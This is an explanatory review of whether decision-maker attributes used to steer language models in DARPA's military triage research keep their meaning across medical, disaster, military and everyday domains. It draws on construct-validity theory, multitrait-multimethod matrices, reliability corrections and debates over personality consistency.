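# Construct validity of decision-maker attributes across medical, disaster, military and everyday domains

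## Decision-maker attributes and the four domains where they are measured

A decision-maker attribute is a scored tendency, such as risk aversion or fairness, that helps explain why competent people choose differently when they cannot agree on a right answer. Psychologists have studied such tendencies for decades. More recently, engineers have used them to steer AI systems, particularly large language models, towards the choices a given person would make. For example, a medic answers hard questions about which casualty to treat first, researchers score the answers, and engineers adjust a model until its answers get a similar score.

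A model can justifiably use the same score for an attribute such as "risk aversion" when it allocates boats in a flood, advises a hospital ward or helps a family settle a quarrel only if the attribute is a single disposition that people carry from setting to setting. If the label covers several dispositions, the score from a model tuned on triage would have no clear meaning in other settings.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The founding document in this area, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines triage as sorting and prioritizing casualties according to the tactical situation, the mission and available resources. A probe is one decision question for a person or an algorithm, usually with a few options. A scenario supplies the circumstances in which the question arises. An attribute,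 in the same document, is any characteristic that indicates which outcomes a decision-maker prefers or how the decision-maker chooses. DARPA's later *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for applicants, defines an attribute more narrowly, as something that shapes experts' decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". This restriction matters because a medic who treats the wrong casualty first after misreading a pulse has made a mistake that reveals nothing about the medic's values.

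An alignment target is the score, or spread of scores, that engineers want a model's choices to match. In the simplest version it is just "high" or "low". It can also be a single number, but Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, found that single numbers worked badly. Alignment scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions that the team had designed to match perfectly. They switched to the whole distribution of a person's answers. Each answer becomes a small smooth bump on the attribute's scale, and the bumps add up to a curve, which statisticians call a kernel density estimate. The team then compares the person's curve P with the model's curve Q by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

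JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two curves coincide. A curve keeps information that an average loses, since a medic who always makes middling choices and one who swings between extremes can have the same mean. But a curve requires more data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, and in one evaluation they used only about a dozen per attribute.

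DARPA defines a domain only as an application area with its own sources of knowledge. Studying transfer between domains also requires considering the stakes, the decider's role, the time available and the rules that apply. In hospital medicine, a clinician owes a duty to the individual patient, can usually consult colleagues and order tests, and works under consent rules and clinical protocols. Disaster response begins when those resources run out. The responder is responsible for many people, often has only minutes, and may have to follow rules that pass over someone a hospital would normally treat. Military decisions add a mission, a chain of command and an enemy. Rules of engagement and the commander's intent can change from one situation to the next, and the decider may be under fire. Everyday decisions mostly have lower stakes, allow time to reconsider and involve no official role.

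A decision-maker's role alone can change what a choice means. Giving a friend first pick of concert tickets is an ordinary act of friendship, but a triage nurse who gives a friend priority for a ventilator commits misconduct. A probe on "fairness" could score both acts the same.

The four domains also overlap. Battlefield triage is both medical and military, and a mass casualty event in a war zone is also a disaster. The overlap with everyday decisions is less obvious. Researchers borrow many of the attributes from psychology and economics, where the subjects were mostly ordinary people.

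### The In the Moment programme

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced the start of the In the Moment programme in March 2022. It described combat, medical triage and disaster relief as operations in which there is often no single right answer. The programme aimed to build and test algorithms that could make such decisions without a human in the loop. Evaluators normally compare a system's output with a known correct answer, but here they had none. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, borrowed a method from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where the edge of an organ is, so evaluators check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. In the Moment applies this method to attributes. Trusted experts answer probes, their scores form a reference distribution, and evaluators check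 where the algorithm's score falls in it.

A good match should then lead a person to trust the algorithm. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm. The founding solicitation outlined two long-term uses. One algorithm, modelled on a group of triage experts, would help soldiers with little medical training. Another would match the commander of a combat support hospital, who would probably have to answer for its decisions.

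According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology identify and measure the attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the aligned algorithms, CACI runs the evaluation, and two other institutes work on policy and ethics. Phase I dealt with triage for small units in austere places. DARPA had planned for Phase II to cover mass casualty events. That phase started in April 2025 and, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, extended the work to cybersecurity.

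The programme never settled on one list of attributes. Cohn and colleagues, who worked on measurement at Soar Technology and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, began with three, which they defined with the help of a retired army physician: willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority on a patient's later quality of life, and priority on the mission. In the next round they used maximization (holding out for the best option), orthodoxy and sacred values. They then chose volume of life (a preference for saving as many people as possible) and quality of life again, because both stand out in triage decisions.

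The evaluation team used four other attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, lists them as merit focus (ranking patients by their moral responsibility for the situation), affiliation focus (ranking them by closeness to the medic's own unit), personal safety, and "search or stay" (choosing between looking for more casualties and treating those already found). Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials in October 2025, and its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives a different set: merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and "quantity of life".

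These changes matter for whether the attributes transfer to other domains. One could look for maximization or sacred values in a police officer or a shopper, but "search or stay" has no obvious counterpart where there are no undiscovered casualties. Some attributes may be hard to find elsewhere precisely because they suit triage well. The names are also inconsistent. "Quantity of life" in the British trials looks like volume of life under a new label, and Cohn and colleagues expand VoL sometimes as "volume of life" and sometimes as "value of life", which ordinarily mean different things.

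### The Medical Triage Alignment dataset

The starting point for language models is a small Phase I dataset of 62 triage scenarios, which Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. The scenarios cover six attributes very unevenly.

| Attribute | What a high scorer tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rule without making exceptions | 3 |
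| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group or past | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer outcomes that vary less | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Seek the greatest net benefit for the group | 21 |

The team drew these attributes from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts. Some of that research is not about combat. The definition of fairness cites a theory from behavioural economics, and Hu and colleagues relate continuing care to "cognitive closure", a trait from personality psychology.

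Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. In one, the decision-maker is the only emergency medical technician in a rural community and is called to a shooting at a convenience store. As a wounded person is being loaded into the ambulance, the technician learns that this patient is the armed robber and that the clerk the robber shot is inside, in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one of them. Driving off with the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading the robber to take the clerk counts as low.

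The scenario's author assigned those labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The team meant the match between option and label to be "obvious to humans", and often it probably is. In the ambulance scenario, though, a technician might take the clerk because the other patient is a robber. That choice is labeled as low continuing care, even though the technician acted on moral desert and may care a great deal about continuity.

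Hu and colleagues steered models with twelve prompts, one for each level of each attribute. Each prompt defines the attribute and describes how to act on it. All twelve also describe the model as working in military medicine, even when the scenario is civilian, like the one with the ambulance. The prompt for the unsteered model mentions only medical triage, so the steered and unsteered prompts differ in setting as well as in attribute. The attribute definition probably has the larger effect, but the design cannot separate it from the effect of the setting.

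The best results needed a further step, which the team calls weighted self-consistency. The model answers each scenario five times under the prompt for the target level and five times under the prompt for the opposite level. An option gains a vote whenever the model picks it under the first prompt and loses one whenever the model picks it under the second:

score(x) = n_target(x) − n_opposite(x)

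Suppose the target is high fairness, and the model picks option A in three of five answers under the "high" prompt and in all five under the "low" prompt. A plain majority vote over the five "high" answers returns A. The weighted vote gives A a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and B a score of 2 − 0 = 2, so it returns B. The method detects which way the definition shifts the model's answers, even when the shift is too small to change the majority. The subtraction seems to account for the improvement, because taking five answers under the target prompt alone did no better than taking one.

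Alignment accuracy is the percentage of answers whose label matches the target, calculated for each attribute and then averaged across all six. Without steering, Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, scored 49.4% against the high targets and 50.6% against the low ones. It reached 79.6% and 76.1% with the defining prompt, and 83.0% and 86.4% with the weighted vote. Mistral 7B did nearly as well, at 80.5% and 84.9%. Falcon 7B stayed below 50% for both high and low targets, even with the full method.

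The two unsteered figures add up to 100% for every model in the study because each answer is checked against both targets and matches exactly one of them. Their average is therefore 50% however the model answers. Each attribute also has equal weight in the averaging, so one protocol focus scenario counts seven times as much as one utilitarianism scenario. Hu and colleagues caution that results for the attributes with the fewest scenarios may be less reliable.

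Other groups have also used the dataset. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses the high and low levels of its six attributes as twelve targets. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested four newer models on it, using a prompt that defined the attribute but no weighted vote, and got average accuracies from 65.7% to 75.3%. Larger and later models did not beat the accuracy of Llama 2 13B with a prompt alone. Kaleido, a specialized model that rates how relevant a value is to an option and whether the value counts for or against that option, reached 82.6%.

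An accuracy of 83% means that in 83% of cases the model picked an option that Hu and colleagues had labelled with the target level. This is evidence that a model can read a definition and recognize the option that fits it, which is a useful ability. They left the comparison with human decision-makers for future work, so the figures do not yet show whether a medic who scores high on fairness elsewhere would choose the "high fairness" option here.

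A more recent approach avoids attribute names. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) splits each emergency triage decision into the probability that the patient needs emergency care and a value judgement about how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary referral. The model receives the value judgement as a ratio between the harms of these two errors, stated in plain language. This instruction leaves less to interpretation than "be risk averse" does. Its scope is also clear, because it covers only missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, not financial or military risks.

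### Competing claims about generality

People inside the programme differ widely on how broadly attributes apply. Cohn and colleagues call them "domain-agnostic" and treat their stability as a principle, which they call invariance. Their example is a medic with a strong preference for saving the most lives, who first treats the casualties with the best odds and turns to the critical ones once enough lives are safe, though the preference has not changed. Cohn and colleagues expect the same methods to work in command and control, rules of engagement and disaster relief.

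The example is plausible, but the principle needs a limit. If any change in behaviour can count as the same preference expressed differently, no result could show that an attribute had failed to carry over. The three studies do not supply that limit, because they all involved triage. One round set its probes in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines, but this varied the setting more than the kind of decision.

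McVay and colleagues instead aim for context-specific alignability, meaning that engineers adapt the system to each domain, task and user. They contrast this with "universal and static alignment". The two views may be less opposed than they sound, since Cohn's team is describing attributes that people keep across situations and McVay's is describing how to set up a machine. The difference still matters in practice, because if attributes are invariant, one session of triage probes could serve for every domain, but if they depend on context, the medic has to answer new probes for each.

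In 2022, DARPA asked for a theory of decision-making that would apply across several defence domains. It also required algorithms to show the same attributes as trusted humans "in the same contexts", reasoning that attributes "may change across scenarios".

Kitware has likewise published both a cautious and a confident statement. Ravichandran and colleagues write that it is "unclear whether these attributes generalize across domains". Half a year later, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) called the company's approach "transferable across domains". Both can be true if the approach is the software. The ALIGN system runs on public opinion surveys as well as on triage, but the survey attributes are region, education and income, not fairness and risk aversion. The programme has also supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).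 In any such extension, the method can work in the new domain without anyone's scores from the first domain carrying over.

The funder, DARPA, treats the matter as open. In August 2025, more than three years after the launch, it asked applicants to its small-business research call (SBIR) to "validate the scientific hypothesis" that people's decisions can be meaningfully linked to attributes, and that attributes are "identifiable and measurable". It also asked for models "resilient to new domains". When applicants asked whether a canonical set of attributes existed, DARPA answered that it did not, and that the research was meant to find attributes that generalize and predict trust. The hypothesis has to be validated first, because nobody can check whether a score keeps its meaning in a new domain before knowing what it measures in the old one.

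## What construct validity requires of an attribute

A medic's risk aversion cannot be observed directly, and no reference standard exists for checking a measurement of it. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for tests that have no adequate criterion to check them against.

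Their case for constructs bears on transfer between domains. A tester who wants to predict how much students' palms sweat after a failed exam needs only the correlation between test and sweating, not a theory. A counsellor forecasting behaviour in a situation nobody has studied has no such correlation and must rely on a general notion such as anxiety. An engineer who applies a triage score to flood relief is in the same position.

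### Predictions, agreement and difference

In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test that correlates 0.50 with palm sweating might measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A test of ambition should correlate with class and aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of such predictions a nomological network. It connects constructs to observable behaviour and to one another.

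For risk aversion in triage, a network might include the predictions that high scorers choose the evacuation route with the less variable outcome, that they do so again a month later, and that their scores are unrelated to their skill at stopping bleeding. Hu and colleagues did not compare their six attributes with human decision-makers, and most of the network for those attributes is still missing.

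Probes in different domains need not look alike. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but they call both "temperature" because a well-supported theory ties both to one quantity. A probe about boats and a probe about hospital beds could likewise both measure fairness, but only with a theory that connects them. Users also have to agree on that theory. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

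When a prediction fails, the researcher can blame the test, the theory or the experiment. The researcher may also split the construct in two, if new data then support the revised version. But nobody can keep claiming construct validity when predictions fail repeatedly. Cohn and colleagues' principle of invariance would become testable if someone specified in advance which changes in behaviour a fixed preference allows.

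In this account, validity is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, at least about 36% is relevant. The relevant share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

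Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits. A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with measures of a different trait. Three subtests of an early social intelligence test correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske saw no sign in these figures that social intelligence was a separate dimension.

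Campbell and Fiske also describe every test as a union of a trait and a method, since people respond to the form of a question as well as to its content. One of their cases resembles the problem of domains. In interviews with 57 people, attitude to one's father correlated 0.64 with attitude to one's boss. The correlations were much lower when one attitude was scored from the interview and the other from a checklist of traits: 0.19 with father scores from the interview, and 0.08 with boss scores from the interview. Campbell and Fiske found no evidence of a general attitude to authority, and much of the 0.64 presumably came from the interview itself. However, the two measures of attitude to the boss correlated −0.10 with each other. The study did not establish a valid measure of that attitude, so it can hardly rule out a link between it and anything else.

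### Where the accounts disagree

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) combines these kinds of evidence into one broad account and identifies two main threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a fairness test would if every probe set a friend against a stranger. It may also pick up construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get low scores even if they know the subject. In triage probes, medical knowledge is an obvious possible source of this variance. Realistic simulations are particularly at risk because people cope with a complicated scene by using clues from the context, and these may have nothing to do with the construct.

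For Messick, validity is a property of how people interpret a score and act on it. The same probes can support one conclusion but not another, and whether a score keeps its meaning in a new setting is always an empirical question. The name of a construct also carries values that need examination. "Merit focus", for instance, sounds like a virtue, but it means ranking patients by blame.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. According to Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the measuring instrument, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw.

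The difference could matter for a triage attribute. In a hypothetical set of probes on moral desert, each medic chooses between a patient who caused the incident and one who did not. High scorers also favour harsh criminal sentences, as expected, and their scores hold steady over a month. But the scores differ because some units have orders to treat attackers last, and people with punitive views tend to join those units.

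On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the moral desert interpretation has passed its tests so far, and a researcher may adopt it until a prediction fails. Campbell and Fiske would require a second method, perhaps an observed exercise, and measures of other attributes in the same study. Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the probes invalid for moral desert whatever the correlations, because beliefs about desert do not produce the answers. Messick's judgment would depend on how the score was used. It might be used to predict who in those same units treats attackers last, but it would not justify building a hospital system around a medic's supposed beliefs.

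The causal question seems the right one for transfer. The order does not apply in a civilian hospital, so the medic's choices will probably change there. But Borsboom's definition does not tell researchers how to find out whether an attribute causes the choices, so those who accept it still need the predictions and comparisons that the older accounts describe.

An attribute is not valid just because engineers took it from psychology. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

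### Jingle and jangle fallacies

When measures share a name, it is easy to skip validating them. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same name. The jangle fallacy is the assumption that they capture different things because their names differ. Wikipedia traces the jingle fallacy to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the paired terms to Truman Kelley in 1927. The psychologist J. Block, quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020), complains that jingle "suggests agreements that do not exist" and that jangle produces useless redundancies.

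Triage research is open to both fallacies. Merit focus, in the In the Moment evaluations, and moral desert, in Hu and colleagues' dataset, look like one attribute with two names, but they may differ because responsibility for a particular shooting is narrower than overall moral merit. If they are the same, two teams are separately collecting evidence they could pool. That is wasteful, but the jingle fallacy is worse for anyone steering a model. An engineer who assumes that "fairness" means the same thing in triage and flood relief will apply a score that may have no bearing on the new decisions, and the software will not flag the error.

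### Four hypotheses about a label

When researchers use the same attribute label in several domains, it could refer to one disposition, to a general disposition together with parts specific to each domain, or to separate dispositions that share only the word. There could also be no stable disposition behind the label, so that people's answers shift from one occasion to the next.

A simple model expresses all four. For a person's score y in a given domain,

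y = intercept + loading × general part + domain part + error

The intercept is the average score in the domain. The general part is the same for a person in every domain, and the loading measures how strongly it affects scores in this one. The domain part is stable but applies only to this domain. Error is whatever would change if the person took a second, equivalent test.

To get the correlation between two domains, put the scores and the general part on a standard scale with variance 1, and assume that the domain parts and errors are unrelated to the general part and to each other. The intercepts are constants and drop out. The two scores then share only the general part, so

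correlation(y₁, y₂) = loading₁ × loading₂

If both loadings are 0.6, the correlation between the two scores is 0.36. The general part accounts for 36% of the variance in each score, because 0.6 squared is 0.36. However, the score in one domain accounts for only about 13% of the variance in the other, because 0.36 squared is about 0.13.

The table uses invented numbers. In the first three rows, 80% of the variance in each score is stable and 20% is error.

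| Hypothesis | Variance from general part | Variance from domain part | Correlation with the other domain | Correlation with a retest in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disposition | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| General part plus domain parts | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Separate dispositions | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No stable disposition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can observe only the two correlations, and without the retest they could not tell the last two hypotheses apart. A zero correlation between triage and everyday fairness might mean that medics have two stable but unrelated dispositions, or that they were guessing both times. A correlation of 0.36 is also ambiguous without the retest. If only 36% of the variance in each score were stable, 0.36 would be the highest correlation that one shared disposition could produce, so it would support the hypothesis of one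 disposition.

Two domains are also too few to recover the loadings. A correlation of 0.36 could come from loadings of 0.6 and 0.6, or from 0.9 and 0.4, in which case the general part would dominate in one domain and barely matter in the other. A third domain fixes each loading, because

loading₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between domains 1 and 2. A fourth makes it possible for the model to fail. If a single general part links medical, disaster, military and everyday scores, then r₁₂ × r₃₄, r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ must all be equal, apart from sampling error, since each is the product of the same four loadings.

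Nearly everyone may choose more cautiously in triage than at home because the stakes are higher. The intercept allows for this shift, which people easily mistake for a change of disposition. If the people who are more cautious than others at home are still more cautious than others in triage, the correlation stays high and one disposition remains a good explanation.

Statistics alone cannot establish what a general factor represents. This applies, for instance, to the general factor that psychologists have proposed for risk preference. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some in pictures, where a general factor made up an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. They declined to interpret the factor, which could have come from experience in workshops or from the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all the tests shared. If all the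 probes in a study are short written vignettes with two options, any link between domains could likewise come from the shared format.

### A worked matrix

Measuring a second attribute helps with this problem. Suppose 500 medics answer probes on risk aversion and fairness, once in triage scenarios and once in everyday ones. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the share of variance not due to error.

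| | Risk aversion, triage | Fairness, triage | Risk aversion, everyday | Fairness, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, triage | (0.80) | | | |
| Fairness, triage | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Risk aversion, everyday | 0.36 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Fairness, everyday | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

Each attribute correlates 0.36 with itself across domains, well above the 0.10 between different attributes in different domains and a little above the 0.30 and 0.25 between different attributes in the same domain. Both attributes therefore meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements, with domains replacing methods. Since the scores are reliable, the pattern supports the view that each attribute has a general part and domain-specific parts.

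If both values of 0.36 rose to nearly 0.80, each label would refer to a single disposition. If they fell to about zero while the reliabilities stayed at 0.80, each label would cover separate dispositions. If the reliabilities fell sharply as well, there would be no stable disposition to carry over between domains. The two attributes could also differ, with fairness varying by domain while risk aversion remained a single disposition.

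Other patterns would cast doubt on the labels themselves. If the correlation between risk aversion and fairness in triage rose from 0.30 to 0.75, the two triage scores would be nearly interchangeable, and something common to the triage probes, such as clinical knowledge, would explain them better than either attribute. If the two values of 0.10 rose to 0.36, risk aversion in triage would predict everyday fairness as well as it predicts everyday risk aversion. The scores would still have a general part, but it would not be specific to either attribute. It might only be a habit of choosing the milder-sounding option.

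Replacing methods with domains changes the meaning of one part of the matrix. A researcher usually wants to remove variance that comes from a method, but variance specific to triage may reflect a real disposition that matters a great deal to anyone building a triage system. Campbell and Fiske allowed for this when they wrote that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester intends to measure. The safest design would vary both domain and method, with written probes and observed exercises in each domain.

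### How short tests hide a real link

Low reliability pulls correlations towards zero. If the errors in two tests are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The true correlation here is the one between the stable parts of the two scores. If it is 0.6 and both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30. A researcher who does not correct for unreliability might report a weak link where a fairly strong one exists.

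Reliability depends heavily on the number of probes. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test after someone makes it n times as long with probes of the same quality:

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

One of Cohn and colleagues' evaluations used about a dozen probes per attribute. If we assume that those probes had a reliability of 0.5, 48 probes would have a reliability of 0.8, and the observed correlation in the example would rise from 0.30 to 0.48. Three probes, the number of protocol focus scenarios in Hu and colleagues' dataset, would have a reliability of only 0.2. With two tests that short, the true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.12.

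Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation, but it also enlarges sampling error. With 50 medics, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.5 doubles both ends, to 0.05 and 1.07. Researchers could not use a study this small to distinguish one disposition from nearly separate ones, and they would need more medics as much as more probes.

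The checklist scores for attitudes to fathers and bosses had reliabilities of 0.24 and 0.34, so even identical attitudes would have correlated only about 0.29. The observed correlation was 0.23, which rises to 0.81 when corrected for unreliability. This does not establish a general attitude to authority, because the correction assumes that the two scores have unrelated errors, and scores from the same checklist probably share some. But it does show that a low raw correlation is little evidence that two attitudes are distinct when the measures are unreliable. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues update Campbell and Fiske's matrix to take account of unreliability. They estimate the correlations between underlying variables from several indicators of each, and apply the logic to domains.

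### When scores from two domains are comparable

A high correlation shows that people keep roughly the same relative positions in both domains. An engineer who copies a number from one domain to another also needs the number to stand for the same amount of the attribute in both. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. They usually test it between groups of people, such as countries or age groups, but the reasoning extends to domains.

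The tests concern individual questions, called items. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines an item's loading as the direct effect of the underlying factor on the answer, and its intercept as the expected answer from someone who is average on the factor. Researchers check three levels in order.

Configural invariance requires the same number of factors in every group, each with the same items. Without it, researchers cannot meaningfully compare scores. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that one more unit of the attribute changes answers by the same amount in every group. Researchers may then compare covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*. For example, they could test whether an extra unit of risk aversion delays evacuation as much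 in a flood as in combat. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts and lets researchers compare averages, such as whether medics are more risk averse than the public. The Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* says that scientists typically stop at the first level that fails and then look for the items responsible.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that risk aversion scores run from 0 to 1. The average medic scores 0.6 on triage probes and 0.4 on household probes, and each standard deviation of the underlying disposition adds 0.2 in both domains, so the loadings are equal but the intercepts differ. If an engineer copies the average medic's 0.6 into a household assistant, the assistant will choose like someone one standard deviation more cautious than that medic. The engineer could avoid this error by copying the medic's position relative to other medics, but would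 need household answers from a comparable group of medics to convert that position into a household score.

Invariance tests across groups of people can use the same question, translated if the groups are from different countries, but tests across domains have to compare different questions, such as a triage probe and a household probe. Researchers must decide which probes correspond, perhaps by writing each pair from one template with the same odds and the same number of people affected. The test result depends partly on how they match the probes.

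Even full invariance would not establish that a disposition carries over from one domain to another. Risk aversion probes could have the same structure, loadings and intercepts in triage and at home, and so give comparable scores, yet measure two unrelated dispositions. To find out whether the dispositions are related, researchers have to give both sets of probes to the same people.

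## General traits, local traits and attributes that exist in one domain only

A medic may order extra tests for her patients but overtake on blind bends when she rides her motorcycle on her days off. She may have one level of risk aversion that shows unevenly, or two unrelated habits. Which explanation is right determines whether her triage score can help predict her decisions outside triage. Psychologists have argued about such cases for about a century, and philosophers joined in later.

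### Honesty tests and the value of averaging

The early evidence came from studies of honesty in schoolchildren that Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published between 1928 and 1930. *Virtue, character and situation* (Webber, 2006) reports that they gave more than eight thousand children aged eight to sixteen chances to cheat on tests, lie about it afterwards, fake an athletic record or take unattended money. Children who cheated in one exam were likely to cheat in the next, but exam cheating did not predict stealing well. Psychologists usually quote an average correlation of 0.23 between two different honesty tests.

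Children may be less settled than adults, so these figures alone are weak evidence about medics. But Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which reviewed decades of research, put the usual correlation between behaviour in different situations at no more than about 0.30. Mischel denied that people have no consistency at all, though many readers took him to mean this. By the time Mischel and Shoda published *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), psychologists widely accepted that the correlations were low but above zero, but they still disagreed about what this meant.

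Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a bad measure of anyone because it depends on mood and luck, which cancel out over many occasions. If any two honesty tests correlate 0.23, the formula for lengthening a test gives an expected correlation of 0.73 between the total of nine tests and the total of nine others.

Epstein was right about this, but it helps less with transfer than it seems to. If every pair of tests correlates r, the correlation between a total over n tests and one new test is

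r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine honesty tests and a correlation of 0.23 between tests, the total score correlates 0.41 with the result of one further test. Adding more tests cannot raise this correlation above √0.23, or 0.48. The total therefore predicts well who is more honest overall, but only moderately well who will take money in a particular test.

The domains included in the average also matter. A hundred triage probes would give the medic a very reliable score, but only for triage. A general score would also have to include her riding, and it would probably come out middling, which would describe her poorly in both domains.

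### If-then profiles

Mischel and Shoda asked whether the variation that averaging removes is itself stable. They used data from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five situations, such as being teased by another child or praised by an adult. The researchers then scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation, which removes the effect of a situation that makes nearly everyone angry. If each child had a single level of aggression plus random noise, a child's profile across the five situations in one sample of occasions would not resemble the profile in another.

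On average, a child's two profiles resembled each other, with mean correlations of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. These correlations are modest, but a model with one level per child predicts zero. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the rest after a warning from an adult but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. Mischel and Shoda conclude that part of a personality is a stable set of if-then relations: if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y.

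Scoring people relative to others may already explain part of the puzzle about the medic. If all medics are careful with patients, she is an average medic and an unusually reckless rider. If she is more careful than her colleagues, Mischel and Shoda would look for a difference between the two situations that matters to her. For example, she might be careful when the risk falls on someone else and careless when it falls only on herself.

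If that guess is right, we would expect her to ride gently with a passenger and take chances with her own safety on a battlefield. If she does both, there is some reason to use her triage score for allocating boats in a flood, where strangers bear the risk, but not for managing her savings.

Since 2001, William Fleeson has treated a trait as a distribution of behaviour. He asked people to report several times a day how outgoing or conscientious they were being. Each person's behaviour varied widely, but their average stayed very stable from week to week. Our medic's distribution for risk-taking would be wide, perhaps with one peak for treating patients and another for driving.

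Cohn and colleagues' alignment curves rest on much the same idea and share a weakness, because a curve does not record which situation produced which answer. A medic who is careful with patients and reckless on the road could have the same curve as one who is the other way round, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two curves would then be zero. The problem remains even if all the probes are about triage, since one medic might be bold with soldiers and cautious with children, and another the opposite.

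### Doris's local traits and two replies

The philosopher John Doris thinks that broad traits are mostly an illusion. He set out this view in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) and developed it in the book *Lack of Character* (2002). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the book's two main conditions for a global trait. The trait must show itself reliably when similar situations recur, which Doris calls stability, and across widely different situations, which he calls consistency. Doris accepts that people are often stable but doubts that many are consistent. He thinks they have local traits, which are stable dispositions confined to a narrow kind of situation. On this view, a medic who is cautious with patients and reckless on a motorcycle has two local traits, and we shouldn't expect either to predict what she does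 with money.

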